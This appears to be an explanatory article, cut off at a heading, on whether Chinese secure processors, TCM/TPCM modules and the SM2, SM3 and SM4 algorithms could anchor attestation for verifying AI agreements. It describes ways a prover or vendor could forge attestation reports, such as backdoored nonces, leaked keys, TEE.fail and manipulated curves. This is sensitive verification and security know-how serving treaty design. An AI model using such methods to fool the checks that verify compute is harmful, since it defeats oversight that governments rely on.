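# Chinese trusted computing standards and secure processors as a root of trust for verifying AI agreements

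## Attestation and why it depends on the chip vendor

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it has loaded. Cloud companies sell it as part of "confidential computing", and the best-known versions come from Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA. China has built its own national cryptographic algorithms, standards for security modules, processors that run protected virtual machines, and AI accelerators with built-in attestation. A Chinese computer can therefore produce this evidence without any key held by a US company.

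Such evidence could matter for agreements on AI. Suppose that the United States and China agreed to test powerful models for certain dangers before deploying them widely. Each would want to check that the other was complying, without handing over its own models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways of checking, one of which relies on security features inside the AI chips themselves. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, here usually a Chinese operator and the state behind it. The verifier is the party doing the checking, usually the United States or a body acting for it. If the prover's data centre runs on Chinese chips, the verifier receives signatures that trace back to a Chinese vendor and has to decide how far to trust them.

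### One attestation from start to finish

A verifier in one country may want to know whether a server in a prover's data centre in another country is running the one program approved for it.

The process begins in the factory, where each chip receives a unique secret. In AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), for example, the secret is fused into the processor die (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*). Such secrets yield a private key for signing, which should never leave the hardware, and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures.

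Anyone with a laptop can make a public key, so the key alone doesn't show where it came from. The vendor therefore issues an endorsement, a signature certifying that the key belongs to a genuine chip it made. A short chain of certificates links the chip's key to a root key that the vendor publishes. Processors from the Chinese company Hygon have the same kind of chain, ending at Hygon's own root key.

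When the server starts, it goes through measured boot: each stage of start-up records a hash of the next stage before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint. Engineers call the hash of a piece of software, recorded before that software runs, a measurement. The worked example from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the reference model of the Internet Engineering Task Force, has three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. The bootloader must have no way to alter what the read-only code recorded about it. A common way to arrange this is to fold every measurement into one running value,

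r_new = H(r_old ‖ m),

where H is the hash function, m is the new measurement and ‖ means joining end to end. Software that starts later can add to r but cannot steer it back to an earlier value. A tampered bootloader therefore leaves its own trace, whatever it goes on to record about the operating system.

The verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into an attestation report and signs it. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists the usual contents of such a report: a hash of the running code, the processor model, the firmware version, an identifier the manufacturer gave to that one chip, and the signature.

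*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces verification to three checks. The signature must hold under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement must match a reference that the verifier trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. The measurement is a hash, which reveals nothing about what a program does, so the verifier has to know beforehand which hash the approved program produces. If the source code is open and compiles the same way every time, the verifier can compute that hash itself. For closed firmware, it normally has to accept the vendor's hash. Intel was more directly involved in its first scheme, in which, as Ménétrey and colleagues describe, the verifier asked an Intel online service whether the signature was valid. A later Intel scheme lets other parties run that check.

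A successful attestation describes the machine only as it was when measured. The nonce shows that the chip signed after the verifier asked, but the measurements may date from start-up, perhaps weeks earlier, and the machine's state may change just after the chip signs. An AI training run can last months. Baker and colleagues point out that on-chip verification needs certain firmware to be present the whole time, and they suggest additions such as a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, or challenges at random moments.

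### Secure boot, security modules and protected environments

Several other technologies share this vocabulary but give a verifier different things. Under secure boot, a chip runs only software that carries an approved signature. Measured boot keeps a record of the software that loads without blocking any of it, and that record is, in the words of the open-source firmware project Dasharo, "only as good as its root". Secure boot alone gives a remote verifier no evidence, because the verifier cannot tell whether the machine is running approved software or its owner has switched the feature off. The vendor normally decides which software is approved, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's key and give that authority to the verifier. For treaties, they have in mind a demanding version of secure boot, in which tampering must leave visible evidence and the chip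 must hold a private key so that its system software can sign messages.

A separate security module is a small chip that stores keys and measurements and signs them on request. The international standard is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and China's counterpart is the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). Neither module inspects the computer it sits in. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM relies on another component to supply its measurements. If malicious firmware supplies the hash of a legitimate program instead of the one running, the module will sign that hash.

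A trusted execution environment (TEE) goes further. It is a part of a processor meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Intel's older design, SGX, protects a piece of a single program, while newer designs protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory under a separate key, so the hypervisor, the software that manages the server's virtual machines, can read only scrambled data. AMD's SEV works this way, as does Hygon's China Secure Virtualization (CSV), which descends from it. Existing programs run inside the virtual machine without changes, but much more code has to be sound than with SGX. ANSSI also warns that the host can give a running TEE extra memory that the attestation report does not cover, so the code present at the start has to check everything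 that loads after it.

Most AI work happens on accelerators, however, and encrypting the main processor's memory does little to protect model weights stored in the accelerator's memory. The accelerator needs its own TEE and keys. Baker and colleagues list NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the designers that have built or announced such features. An AI server may then contain several chips that each sign their own evidence. Birkholz and colleagues call this a composite device, in which a lead component gathers evidence from the others and passes it on. The verifier must be satisfied that every chip and every vendor involved can be trusted.

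### What the verifier takes on trust

Each layer depends on the one below it, and nothing sits below the lowest layer to measure it. Chinese vendors describe this structure in the same terms as everyone else. Kunpeng's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing*, documentation for Huawei's line of server processors, explains that higher software cannot defend against an attack from the firmware underneath it. The bottom layer is the root of trust, meaning the hardware, code and keys that a verifier must trust without proof because every later check depends on them. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, calls these components "inherently trusted" and says they must therefore be secure by design. In practice the vendor vouches for them, and the verifier accepts four things on the vendor's word.

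1. The vendor generated the keys privately and nobody kept a copy. Some factories make the key outside the chip and then load it in. At some point along that path the key has to exist unencrypted, as Birkholz and colleagues observe, and its protection can be anything from a sealed region of silicon to a locked door. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, writes that the vendor of a TEE knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. Whoever has a copy can sign a flawless report for a program that never ran. Generating the key inside the chip helps, provided that the chip really does so.

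2. The vendor endorsed only real chips. Its root key can certify any public key, including one that belongs to an ordinary program imitating a chip. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the point bluntly: nothing in the protocol stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations. They would not need to steal a key from any chip.

3. The vendor's firmware updates are honest. A chip accepts an update because it carries the vendor's signature, and the update could contain code that records false measurements. The report does include a version number, which is useful only to someone who knows what that version does. Baker and colleagues treat the designer's reference measurements as suspect for the same reason, and propose that both sides emulate a compliant start-up together and take the hashes from that.

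4. The published design is the one in the silicon. A vendor could publish an excellent security block and then include it in the chip as a decoy, unconnected to anything that matters. Even a faithful copy of the published design may contain a backdoor that reviewers missed, so the verifier has two problems here. Much hardware-security research distrusts only the factory. Distrusting the designer as well is harder.

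If any of the four fails, the signature can still hold, the measurement can still match and the nonce can still be fresh.

A verifier can remove part of this dependence by storing the keys of particular devices it has analysed instead of the vendor's root key. Birkholz and colleagues describe this option for owners who want to trust only a few known machines. With this approach, the vendor cannot add nonexistent chips to the count, which resolves the second item, but the other three remain.

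### Why a cloud customer accepts this and a rival state cannot

Ordinary cloud customers accept all four because without a TEE they must trust the cloud company, which runs the machine and can read its memory. With one, they trust a chip vendor that has little reason to want their data. NCSC's *Confidential computing* (2025), a brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts that a cloud provider and a vendor could collude, but judges this extremely difficult to do, let alone to keep secret. The industry's threat model is similar. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) sets the goal of making attacks not "economically or logically viable", acknowledges that states may weigh the economics differently, and leaves attacks during chip manufacture and key injection out of scope. ANSSI also excludes anyone with the power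 to coerce suppliers. A US verifier facing a Chinese prover would normally have to plan for this excluded case. The Chinese state may be able to direct the vendor, could order a second set of keys and classify the order, and would have a motive in a serious dispute. Baker and colleagues accordingly plan for the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user all colluding under one government. (A Chinese verifier would have the same worry about an American vendor.) So the verifier cannot assume, as cloud customers do, that the vendor is unlikely to collude, although some treaty tasks require less trust in the vendor than others.

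Even if the vendor is honest, the prover may be able to tamper with the machine because it sits in the prover's own building. In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that places a device between the memory modules and their slots. Sakurai attributes the weakness to encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, which lets an observer work out secrets. On Intel's SGX and TDX, where the attestation key passes through main memory, the attacker can recover the key and forge reports. *Attestable Audit* (2026) puts the cost of the equipment under a thousand dollars and recommends that a neutral party host the machine. Sakurai proposes that a trustworthy organisation certify which chips it guards. Both remedies work well when the party guarding the machine has no reason to cheat, but under an AI agreement that party is, by default, the one being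 inspected.

### Secrecy for the owner, integrity for the checker

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment in which outsiders cannot view the data, alter the data, or alter the code. For arms-control purposes, the first property provides secrecy and the other two provide integrity. In a safety test of a Chinese model, the prover mainly cares about secrecy, so that nobody steals the weights, while the verifier mainly cares about integrity, so that the result comes from the agreed test on the agreed model.

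If a Chinese vendor built a backdoor into its chip under state direction, the verifier could not rely on the attestation result, though the prover would have little fear for its weights. With an American chip, the verifier would trust the result, but the prover would worry that its weights could leak. The two assurances don't have to come from the same company. Baker and colleagues sketch a jointly secured computing cluster in which the verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the prover monitors everything that leaves the room.

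The division is less clean than this suggests, because the verifier also has a secret to protect, the test questions. A prover that sees them in advance can prepare the model for them. In a well-designed system, the verifier sends the questions encrypted and releases the key only after a successful attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that a colluding manufacturer could not necessarily decrypt a TEE that is already running, and might only be able to introduce a fake one. That would still expose the questions, because the verifier would send them to the fake TEE.

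## The SM2, SM3 and SM4 algorithms

Attestation on a Chinese machine relies on three national algorithms. SM3 hashes software to produce measurements, SM2 signs the attestation report and the certificates behind it, and SM4 encrypts data, such as a virtual machine's memory or the test questions a verifier sends. SM is short for *ShāngMì*, which means "commercial cryptography". The nearest Western equivalents are SHA-256 for hashing, ECDSA for signing and AES for encryption. China's security modules and Hygon's certificates both use SM algorithms.

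Anyone who broke SM4 could read secrets, most of which belong to the machine's owner. Breaking SM2 or SM3 could let someone fake a report, so the security of those two matters more to the verifier.

### Origin and standards

China's Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA), now the State Cryptography Administration, published SM2 and SM3 in 2010. Xiaoyun Wang, the lead designer of SM3, was already well known for breaking the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. SM3 became a Chinese industry standard in 2012, a national standard in 2016 and an ISO standard in 2017, according to *The SM3 Cryptographic Hash Function*, an English specification by Shen, Lee and colleagues from January 2018. The drafters of the national standard came from Tsinghua University, a government testing centre, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an engineering university of the People's Liberation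 Army.

SM2 took a similar path, becoming an industry standard in 2012 and a national one in 2016. It is also in ISO/IEC 14888, the international standard for digital signatures, according to the documentation for RustCrypto's *sm2 0.13.1*, an open-source library. SM4 is older. Lü Shuwang designed it, according to *So What Is SM2?* (2023), and by 2008 it was part of WAPI, China's standard for wireless networks, under the name SMS4. It became a national standard in 2016, and *affine equivalence based key recovery attacks* (2025), a study of SM4 software, lists it as an ISO standard too.

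ISO adoption means that the specifications are public, so a US verifier can write its own program to check SM2 signatures, or use a library such as RustCrypto's, without running any Chinese code. Adoption doesn't prove that an algorithm is secure, and Shen and colleagues state that SM3 comes with no formal security proof.

### How SM2 signs a report

SM2 works on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where all arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. A fixed rule, called addition, combines any two points into a third. All users share a starting point G, and adding n copies of G gives the curve's zero point. The chip's private key is a number d, and its public key is the point P = dG, the sum of d copies of G. Computing P from d takes a fraction of a second, but recovering d from P requires solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm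 problem. Pollard's rho, the standard general method, takes roughly 2^128 point additions on a 256-bit curve like SM2's.

To sign a report, the chip does the following:

1. It computes e, an SM3 hash of the report together with the signer's identity, the curve and the public key.
2. It picks a fresh random number k, computes the point kG, and takes that point's x-coordinate, x1.
3. It computes r = e + x1 modulo n.
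4. It computes s = (k − r·d)/(1 + d) modulo n.

The signature is the pair (r, s). In the rare cases where these values are degenerate, such as r = 0, the chip starts again with another k.

The verifier knows e, r, s and P, but neither k nor d. It computes the point sG + (r + s)P, adds e to that point's x-coordinate, and accepts if the result equals r modulo n. This works because P = dG, so that

sG + (r + s)P = (s(1 + d) + r·d)G = kG.

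The chip chose s to make the bracket equal k. The verifier therefore arrives at the same point as the chip without learning k.

A toy curve shows the arithmetic. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with G = (5, 1), for which n = 19. Let the private key be d = 7, so that P = 7G = (0, 6), and let the report hash to e = 4. The chip picks k = 10 and finds 10G = (7, 11), so x1 = 7 and r = 4 + 7 = 11. Then

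s = (10 − 11·7)/(1 + 7) = −67/8 = 13 modulo 19.

(Dividing by 8 means multiplying by 12, because 8·12 = 96, which is 1 modulo 19.) The signature is (11, 13). The verifier computes 13G + 24P, which equals 13G + 5P because 24 is 5 modulo 19. The sum is the point (7, 11). Adding its x-coordinate to e gives 7 + 4 = 11, which matches r.

### The one-time number k

Anyone who learns k can recover the private key. Multiplying out the formula for s gives s + s·d = k − r·d, and collecting the terms in d gives

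d = (k − s)/(r + s) modulo n.

In the toy example, one signature and its k are enough to compute this as (10 − 13)/(11 + 13) = 16/5 = 7, since dividing by 5 modulo 19 means multiplying by 4.

Using the same k twice is just as bad, and then the attacker doesn't have to learn k at all. Suppose that the chip signs a second report, with e = 9, and again uses k = 10. The new signature is (16, 11). An observer can spot the repetition because r − e is 7 both times. Subtracting one signature equation from the other removes k and leaves

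d = (s₂ − s₁)/((r₁ + s₁) − (r₂ + s₂)) = (11 − 13)/(5 − 8) = 7 modulo 19.

A poor random-number generator does similar damage. If a chip could produce only a trillion different values of k, an attacker with a single report could try them all, compute a candidate d from each, and stop when dG equals the public key.

These are accidents, and a verifier might notice some of them. But a vendor could deliberately build the chip to compute each k from a secret number and a counter, using a strong cipher, so that the values would look random to anyone without the secret. The vendor could then use one published report to work out k and then d, and forge reports from that chip for the rest of its life. This would work even if the chip had generated d internally and the vendor had never held a copy.

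ECDSA has the same weakness, so replacing SM2 with the American algorithm would not help. Deterministic signing, in which the chip computes k from the private key d and the message, partly addresses the problem of bad generators. However, an outsider cannot confirm that a chip does this, because checking k requires d. A verifier could check whether two signatures on the same message match, but a chip that computed k by a different secret rule could also pass. The circuit that generates keys and random numbers therefore deserves more of a verifier's attention than the SM2 equations, and assessing it requires examining the chip.

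### SM3 and what a collision would allow

SM3 turns an input of almost any length into a 256-bit hash. It first pads the input and cuts it into blocks of 512 bits. Each block is 16 words of 32 bits, which SM3 expands into 132 words. Eight 32-bit registers, A to H, hold the running state, and each block updates them in 64 steps. A step j computes two new values:

TT1 = FF(A, B, C) + D + SS2 + W′_j

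TT2 = GG(E, F, G) + H + SS1 + W_j

Here W_j and W′_j are two of the expanded message words, and SS1 and SS2 are mixtures of A, E and a constant. TT1 becomes the new A, and a scrambled version of TT2 becomes the new E. The other registers move along one place, and two of them also have their bits rotated. FF and GG are bitwise functions that use only exclusive-or (XOR) for the first 16 steps and are nonlinear after that. After the block's 64 steps, SM3 XORs the registers with the values they held before the block.

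SM3 has much the same architecture as SHA-256. One of Wang's main changes was to feed two message-derived words into every step instead of one, so that each bit of the message affects the state sooner.

How much a weakness in SM3 would help a cheating prover depends on who wrote the approved program. If the prover wrote it, the prover could look for a collision, meaning two programs with the same hash, one harmless and one not, then submit the harmless one for approval and run the other. Blind search for a collision in a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 trials. If the verifier wrote the program, the prover would need a second program that matches a hash it didn't choose, which takes about 2^256 trials. This gives verifiers a reason to write the approved code themselves, or at least to add unpredictable data of their own before anyone hashes it.

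### SM4

SM4 encrypts blocks of 128 bits under a 128-bit key. It splits the block into four words of 32 bits and runs 32 rounds, each of which produces one new word:

X_{i+4} = X_i ⊕ L(S(X_{i+1} ⊕ X_{i+2} ⊕ X_{i+3} ⊕ K_i))

K_i is the round key, which SM4 derives from the main key. S replaces each of the word's four bytes using a fixed table of 256 entries called an S-box, and L mixes the result with rotated copies of itself. Decryption uses the same procedure with the round keys in reverse order.

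The S-box is the only nonlinear part of SM4, so the cipher's strength depends heavily on it. Saarinen (2020), in *A Lightweight ISA Extension for AES and SM4*, explains that the S-boxes of AES and SM4 both take inverses in a finite field of 256 elements, and differ only in the linear steps before and after. He used this similarity to design one small circuit that serves both ciphers. A hidden trapdoor in SM4's S-box would have to be in those linear steps, because the US government standardised the same inversion in AES. Saarinen also warns that software that looks up the S-box in memory can leak the key through small differences in timing, which dedicated hardware instructions avoid.

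### How far public attacks have reached

Cryptographers usually measure a cipher's security margin by attacking versions of it with fewer rounds. An attack counts if it takes less work than trying every key, even if nobody could ever run it.

*Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis of Reduced SMS4 Block Cipher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2008) describes two attacks on 22 of SM4's 32 rounds. The linear attack uses a relation between certain bits of the plaintext, ciphertext and key that holds slightly more or slightly less than half the time. The differential attack encrypts pairs of plaintexts with a chosen difference and looks for the difference it tends to produce. This attack needs 2^123 bytes of memory, which would fill about 10^24 ten-terabyte hard drives.

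Five years later, Liu and Chen (2013), in *Improved Linear Attacks on the Chinese Block Cipher Standard*, attacked 23 rounds using a relation that spans 19. The probability that the relation holds differs from one half by only 2^−62.27. The data a linear attack needs grows with the inverse square of this bias, so the attack needs about 2^124.5 known plaintexts, when only 2^128 blocks exist. Li and Sun (2025) returned to differential attacks. An earlier 19-round pattern, supposedly optimal, had led to an attack slower than blind search because it was poor at discarding useless pairs early on. They found better patterns with an automated search. Their 23-round attack takes slightly more data than the earlier ones but less time and memory, and it is more likely to succeed. The attacks did not go beyond 23 rounds in the twelve years between these two papers.

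Mendel, Nad and Schläffer produced actual collisions for 20 of SM3's 64 steps in *Finding Collisions for Round-Reduced SM3* (2013). They adapted an automated tool they had built for SHA-256. It looks for a small difference between two messages that spreads through the registers and then cancels out. A cluster of 72 machines found a suitable pattern in under an hour, and finding messages that followed it then took seconds. They also reached 24 steps with a free-start collision, in which the attacker can also choose the registers' starting values. SM3 fixes those values, so this result is mainly a warning sign.

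In *Improved preimage and pseudo-collision attacks on SM3 hash function*, Zou and Dong (2018) extended the preimage attack, which finds an input for a given hash, from 30 steps to 32. In *Improved boomerang attacks on SM3*, Bai, Yu and colleagues went furthest, reaching 37 steps. A boomerang attack finds sets of four related inputs that behave less randomly than they should, but it does not produce a collision or a forged measurement. Bai and colleagues put the complexity of the 37-step attack at 2^93, whereas Shen and colleagues list it as 2^192.

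Collision attacks on SHA-256 had been stuck at 31 of its 64 steps for over a decade when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 37 in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. Others soon reached 38 steps, and produced an actual collision at 36. In November, Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026) described a 39-step attack in *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*. Parts of it began as entries on a public board for hash-function attacks. They estimate its complexity at 2^98.7, well below the 2^128 of blind search but still far too much computation for anyone to run.

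| Algorithm | Attack | Reach | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM4 | Linear | 22 of 32 rounds | 2^117 known plaintexts; 2^109.86 encryptions plus 2^120.39 arithmetic operations | Kim and colleagues |
| SM4 | Differential | 22 of 32 rounds | 2^118 chosen plaintexts; 2^125.71 encryptions | Kim and colleagues |
| SM4 | Linear | 23 of 32 rounds | About 2^124.5 known plaintexts, estimated from the bias | Liu and Chen |
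| SM4 | Differential | 23 of 32 rounds | Slightly more data, less time and memory than earlier 23-round attacks | Li and Sun |
| SM3 | Collision | 20 of 64 steps | Practical | Mendel and colleagues |
| SM3 | Free-start collision | 24 of 64 steps | Practical | Mendel and colleagues |
| SM3 | Preimage | 30 of 64 steps | 2^249 | Shen and colleagues |
| SM3 | Preimage | 32 of 64 steps | Below the 2^256 of blind search | Zou and Dong |
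| SM3 | Boomerang | 37 of 64 steps | 2^93 | Bai and colleagues |
| SHA-256 | Collision | 36 of 64 steps | Practical | Porechna and colleagues |
| SHA-256 | Collision | 39 of 64 steps | 2^98.7 | Porechna and colleagues |

On these figures SM3 looks safer than SHA-256, with collisions known for 31% of its steps compared with 61% for SHA-256. The comparison probably overstates SM3's safety. Mendel and colleagues remarked in 2013 that SM3 had received little analysis for a standard hash function, and the SM3 results in the table all date from 2018 or earlier, before improved tools raised SHA-256's record from 31 steps to 39 after years without progress. SM3's record could jump in the same way, though the 20-step collision is still 44 steps short of the full function.

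SM4's security margin is close to that of AES. The best attacks on 128-bit AES that are clearly faster than brute force have long reached seven of its ten rounds, or 70%, compared with 72% for SM4. Work such as *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still concerns versions with fewer rounds. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because an AES round changes the whole block while an SM4 round replaces a quarter of it.

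### Where the SM2 curve came from

SM2's security also depends on the curve it uses. Some curves are known to be weak, and standards exclude them. The concern is that a curve could have a weakness known only to its author.

In the SM2 standard, OSCCA recommends a single 256-bit curve, y² = x³ − 3x + b, and gives values for the prime p and the coefficient b without explaining how it chose them. DiSSECT's *OSCAA SM2*, an entry in a public database of standard curves, records that the standard specifies neither a generation method nor any security conditions for the curve. An annex to the standard describes a checkable method, in which the curve's author hashes a seed to produce the coefficients and publishes the seed. The recommended curve has no published seed, so nobody can tell whether OSCCA used the annex's method. ANSSI published a curve in 2011 with equally little explanation.

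*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) works out what a dishonest author could do with this freedom. It is written as mock advice to a saboteur who secretly knows how to break a small fraction of all curves and wants one of them to become a standard. The researchers had no real secret weakness, so they used recognisable patterns in b instead. If they could find an acceptable curve with a rare pattern, a saboteur could find one with an equally rare weakness. The project is known as BADA55, after a string of digits that the researchers planted in their curves.

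The researchers first considered users who check a curve only for publicly known weaknesses, which is all anyone can do with the SM2 curve. They set the curve's coefficient b to a repeating pattern, then kept adding 1 until the curve passed every public test. This took 1,131 increments and 78 minutes on one processor core. In a separate experiment, about one in 111 random curves passed the basic tests, so a saboteur who knew of a few hundred secretly weak curves could expect to find one that passed.

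The researchers then showed that hashed seeds provide less protection than they seem to. A saboteur cannot choose b directly, but can try seeds until one gives a weak curve and then present that seed as the first one tried. With 41 graphics cards, the researchers took less than seven hours to find a 256-bit curve whose b began with eight chosen hexadecimal digits, a pattern that occurs once in 2^32 curves. Users of such curves are only verifying "a hash computation", as the BADA55 Research Team put it elsewhere, and the curves would pass even if the seeds involved no randomness. Deriving seeds from familiar constants such as π or e doesn't prevent this. The curve's designer still has to pick the constant, the hash function, the seed length and the way of counting from one seed to the next, and enough combinations look reasonable that a saboteur can search them for a weak curve. So if OSCCA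 had followed the annex and published a seed, it would have ruled out very rare weaknesses but not moderately rare ones.

Statistical testing offers another check. *Distinguisher of Standard & Simulated Elliptic Curves via Traits*, by Sedláček, Suchánek and Dufka, presents a tool that computes more than 20 properties of a standard curve and compares them with those of many curves simulated using the standard's own generation method. This comparison cannot be made for SM2, because OSCCA published no generation method. Researchers can still compare the SM2 curve with others of the same size and look for unusual properties, but a weakness known only to OSCCA might not show up in any property that outsiders have thought to compute.

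### The NIST seeds

The United States had a similar problem for a quarter of a century. NIST published its curves in 2000 with seeds that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. The usual story was that an NSA mathematician had hashed a joke sentence and forgotten the wording. In October 2026 a Claude model found that the seeds actually came from drand48, an ordinary random-number generator that the NSA had initialized from the computer's clock (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026).

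Valsorda (2026) wrote his own program to confirm it, as described in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, was the 1,842nd that the generator produced after starting on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC. The 876th seed from the same start also gave a valid curve, which NIST never published. Overall, about half of the valid seeds went unused, and nobody has worked out why.

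Even so, the finding sharply limits what the NSA could have done. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have started the generator at any of those seconds and taken any of the first 16 valid curves, it had about a billion curves to choose from, or 30 bits of freedom. The most detailed public proposal for how it might have planted a weak curve, by Bernstein and Tanja Lange, needed 70 bits. A billion choices would still have been enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million, but researchers studying elliptic curves would have had to miss such a common weakness for more than 25 years.

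OSCCA could have chosen b from nearly 2^256 values, and there is no seed to trace it back to. If OSCCA kept records of how it chose the curve, it could publish them so that outsiders could check whether its procedure produces b.

### What public cryptanalysis can rule out

A prover with only published methods cannot break the full SM3 or SM4, and it cannot recover an SM2 key from a sound chip. That conclusion can be relied on for less time than it could have been a few years ago. Cryptography researchers formed a new group in late November 2026 amid speculation that AI can break encryption (Wheatley, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*, 2026). In December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses behind a recent NSA warning (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model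 Testing*, 2026). NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, but SM2 isn't one of them and relies on the same mathematical problem as ECDSA. An agreement meant to last for years should let the parties replace its signature algorithm.

Public research provides much less evidence about weaknesses that someone is keeping secret. There is no evidence that the SM2 curve has one, and the Chinese state could carry out many forgeries without one by ordering the vendor to sign a false certificate. A secret weakness would be most useful against a verifier that had stopped relying on the vendor's root key and instead stored the public keys of particular chips it had examined. Someone who could break the curve could compute those chips' private keys from the public ones and forge their reports without touching the hardware.

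The two governments could remove this risk by generating a new curve together, since SM2's equations work on any suitable curve. Each side would commit to a secret random number before either revealed its own, and a procedure fixed beforehand would derive the curve from both numbers, so that neither side could control the result. The chips would then need new keys on that curve and firmware that supports it. Changing the curve would not stop a chip from leaking k.

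## China's trusted computing modules: TCM and TPCM

Chinese standards define two components that measure what a computer is running. The TCM is China's counterpart to the TPM. The Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) is a separate controller that starts before the main processor, checks the firmware that the processor is about to run, and can halt the machine. A TPCM relies on a TCM for its cryptography, so a server with a TPCM also has a TCM.

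### Why China wrote its own standards

Until 2020, Chinese law restricted the use of foreign security chips. Covington's *China Enacts Encryption Law* (2019) says that, under regulations first adopted in 1999, organisations could generally use only approved encryption products made in China, although foreign entities had an exception. ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a set of conference slides, lists TPM chips among the products that needed Chinese certification. The old rules probably explain why Lenovo does not support the built-in TPM on a server for mainland China, where customers can add a TCM or TPM card instead (Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM*).

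The technical case for a different design came largely from Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering whose team works at Beijing University of Technology. *The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2016) divides trusted computing into three generations. The first used redundancy and backups to make computers reliable. In the second, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the TPM, added a chip that stores and reports measurements. Shen's group objects that this left the computer's architecture unchanged and that the chip is passive, running only when other components call it. Their "Trusted Computing 3.0" adds a protective system alongside the computer to check it continuously and intervene. They compare this system to an immune system that distinguishes "self" from "non-self".

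The comparison overstates the protection, because much of the checking only compares hashes with a list of approved values, so an approved program with an exploitable bug still passes. But the idea has strong official support. An industry alliance formed in 2014 to promote it and had more than 180 members by 2016. The Ministry of Public Security led the creation of a demonstration base that links Trusted Computing 3.0 to China's main cybersecurity scheme.

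### What the rules require

China's multi-level protection scheme has its legal basis in the Cybersecurity Law. It sorts computer systems into five levels by the harm an attack could do, and sets requirements for each. *GB/T 28448—2019* (2019) describes how inspectors should test whether systems meet them. ("GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, and "GM/T" a cryptographic industry standard.) At level 2, an operator "may" use a root of trust to verify a computer's boot program, system software, important settings and applications, with an alarm if a check fails. Level 3 adds checks at key moments while an application runs.

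An inspector who finds no such verification must mark the item as unmet or only partly met, even though the word "may" suggests that it is optional. For malware protection, level 3 accepts either ordinary anti-malware software or "active immune" verification. These clauses call for a root of trust without naming the TCM or TPCM, so other hardware could presumably satisfy them.

The Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, replaced compulsory approval of commercial encryption products with voluntary certification. The multi-level protection scheme can still affect which products a company may buy, according to Steptoe's *The New Chinese Encryption Regime*. Sek's *The Evolution and Regulation of Commercial Cryptography* (2023) says that amended regulations made certified products mandatory in some cases, but left it unclear whether Chinese algorithms would be mandatory too. A verifier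 therefore can't assume that every Chinese data centre has TCMs or TPCMs, and an agreement that depended on these modules would have to require them.

### Keys, registers and reports in the TCM

Two State Cryptography Administration standards describe the TCM. GM/T 0011, *Trusted computing functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform* (2023), sets out the overall design. GM/T 0012, *Trusted computing interface specification of trusted cryptography module* (2020), defines the commands.

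Each TCM has an endorsement key, which the manufacturer generates to identify the chip. Before the computer goes into use, "a trusted party" signs a certificate that ties the key to that one chip.

The TCM signs reports with attestation keys, which it generates internally, rather than with its endorsement key. One chip can have many attestation keys. In commercial use this protects privacy, because two services cannot easily tell that they are dealing with the same computer. A treaty verifier counting machines needs to be able to tell, so it should count endorsement keys. Otherwise a single chip could be passed off as several.

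An operator might try to trick the TCM into signing a forged report. GM/T 0011 guards against this by having the TCM begin every report it writes with a special value. Anyone who asks the TCM to sign the hash of outside data must supply a ticket showing that the data can't be mistaken for a genuine report.

Measurements go into platform configuration registers, which follow the hashing rule given earlier. After a dozen measurements, a register holds a single number that is hard to interpret by itself, so the computer also keeps an event log. For each measurement, GM/T 0012 requires the log to record at least the component that made it, the object measured, the result, the time, and the register's value before and after.

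To check a report, the verifier starts from the register's initial value, hashes in each measurement from the log in order, and compares the result with the value the TCM signed. If the operator has deleted or altered a measurement, the values will differ, so the log can be stored on an ordinary disk. The verifier still has to recognise every hash in the log, and an entry for unknown firmware is as much of a problem as a missing one.

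On a computer with only a TCM, the chain of measurements starts with a small piece of BIOS (start-up firmware) code that runs on the main processor. No earlier component checks that code. According to GM/T 0011, its correctness "is guaranteed by the producer of the trusted component".

### How the TCM differs from TPM 2.0

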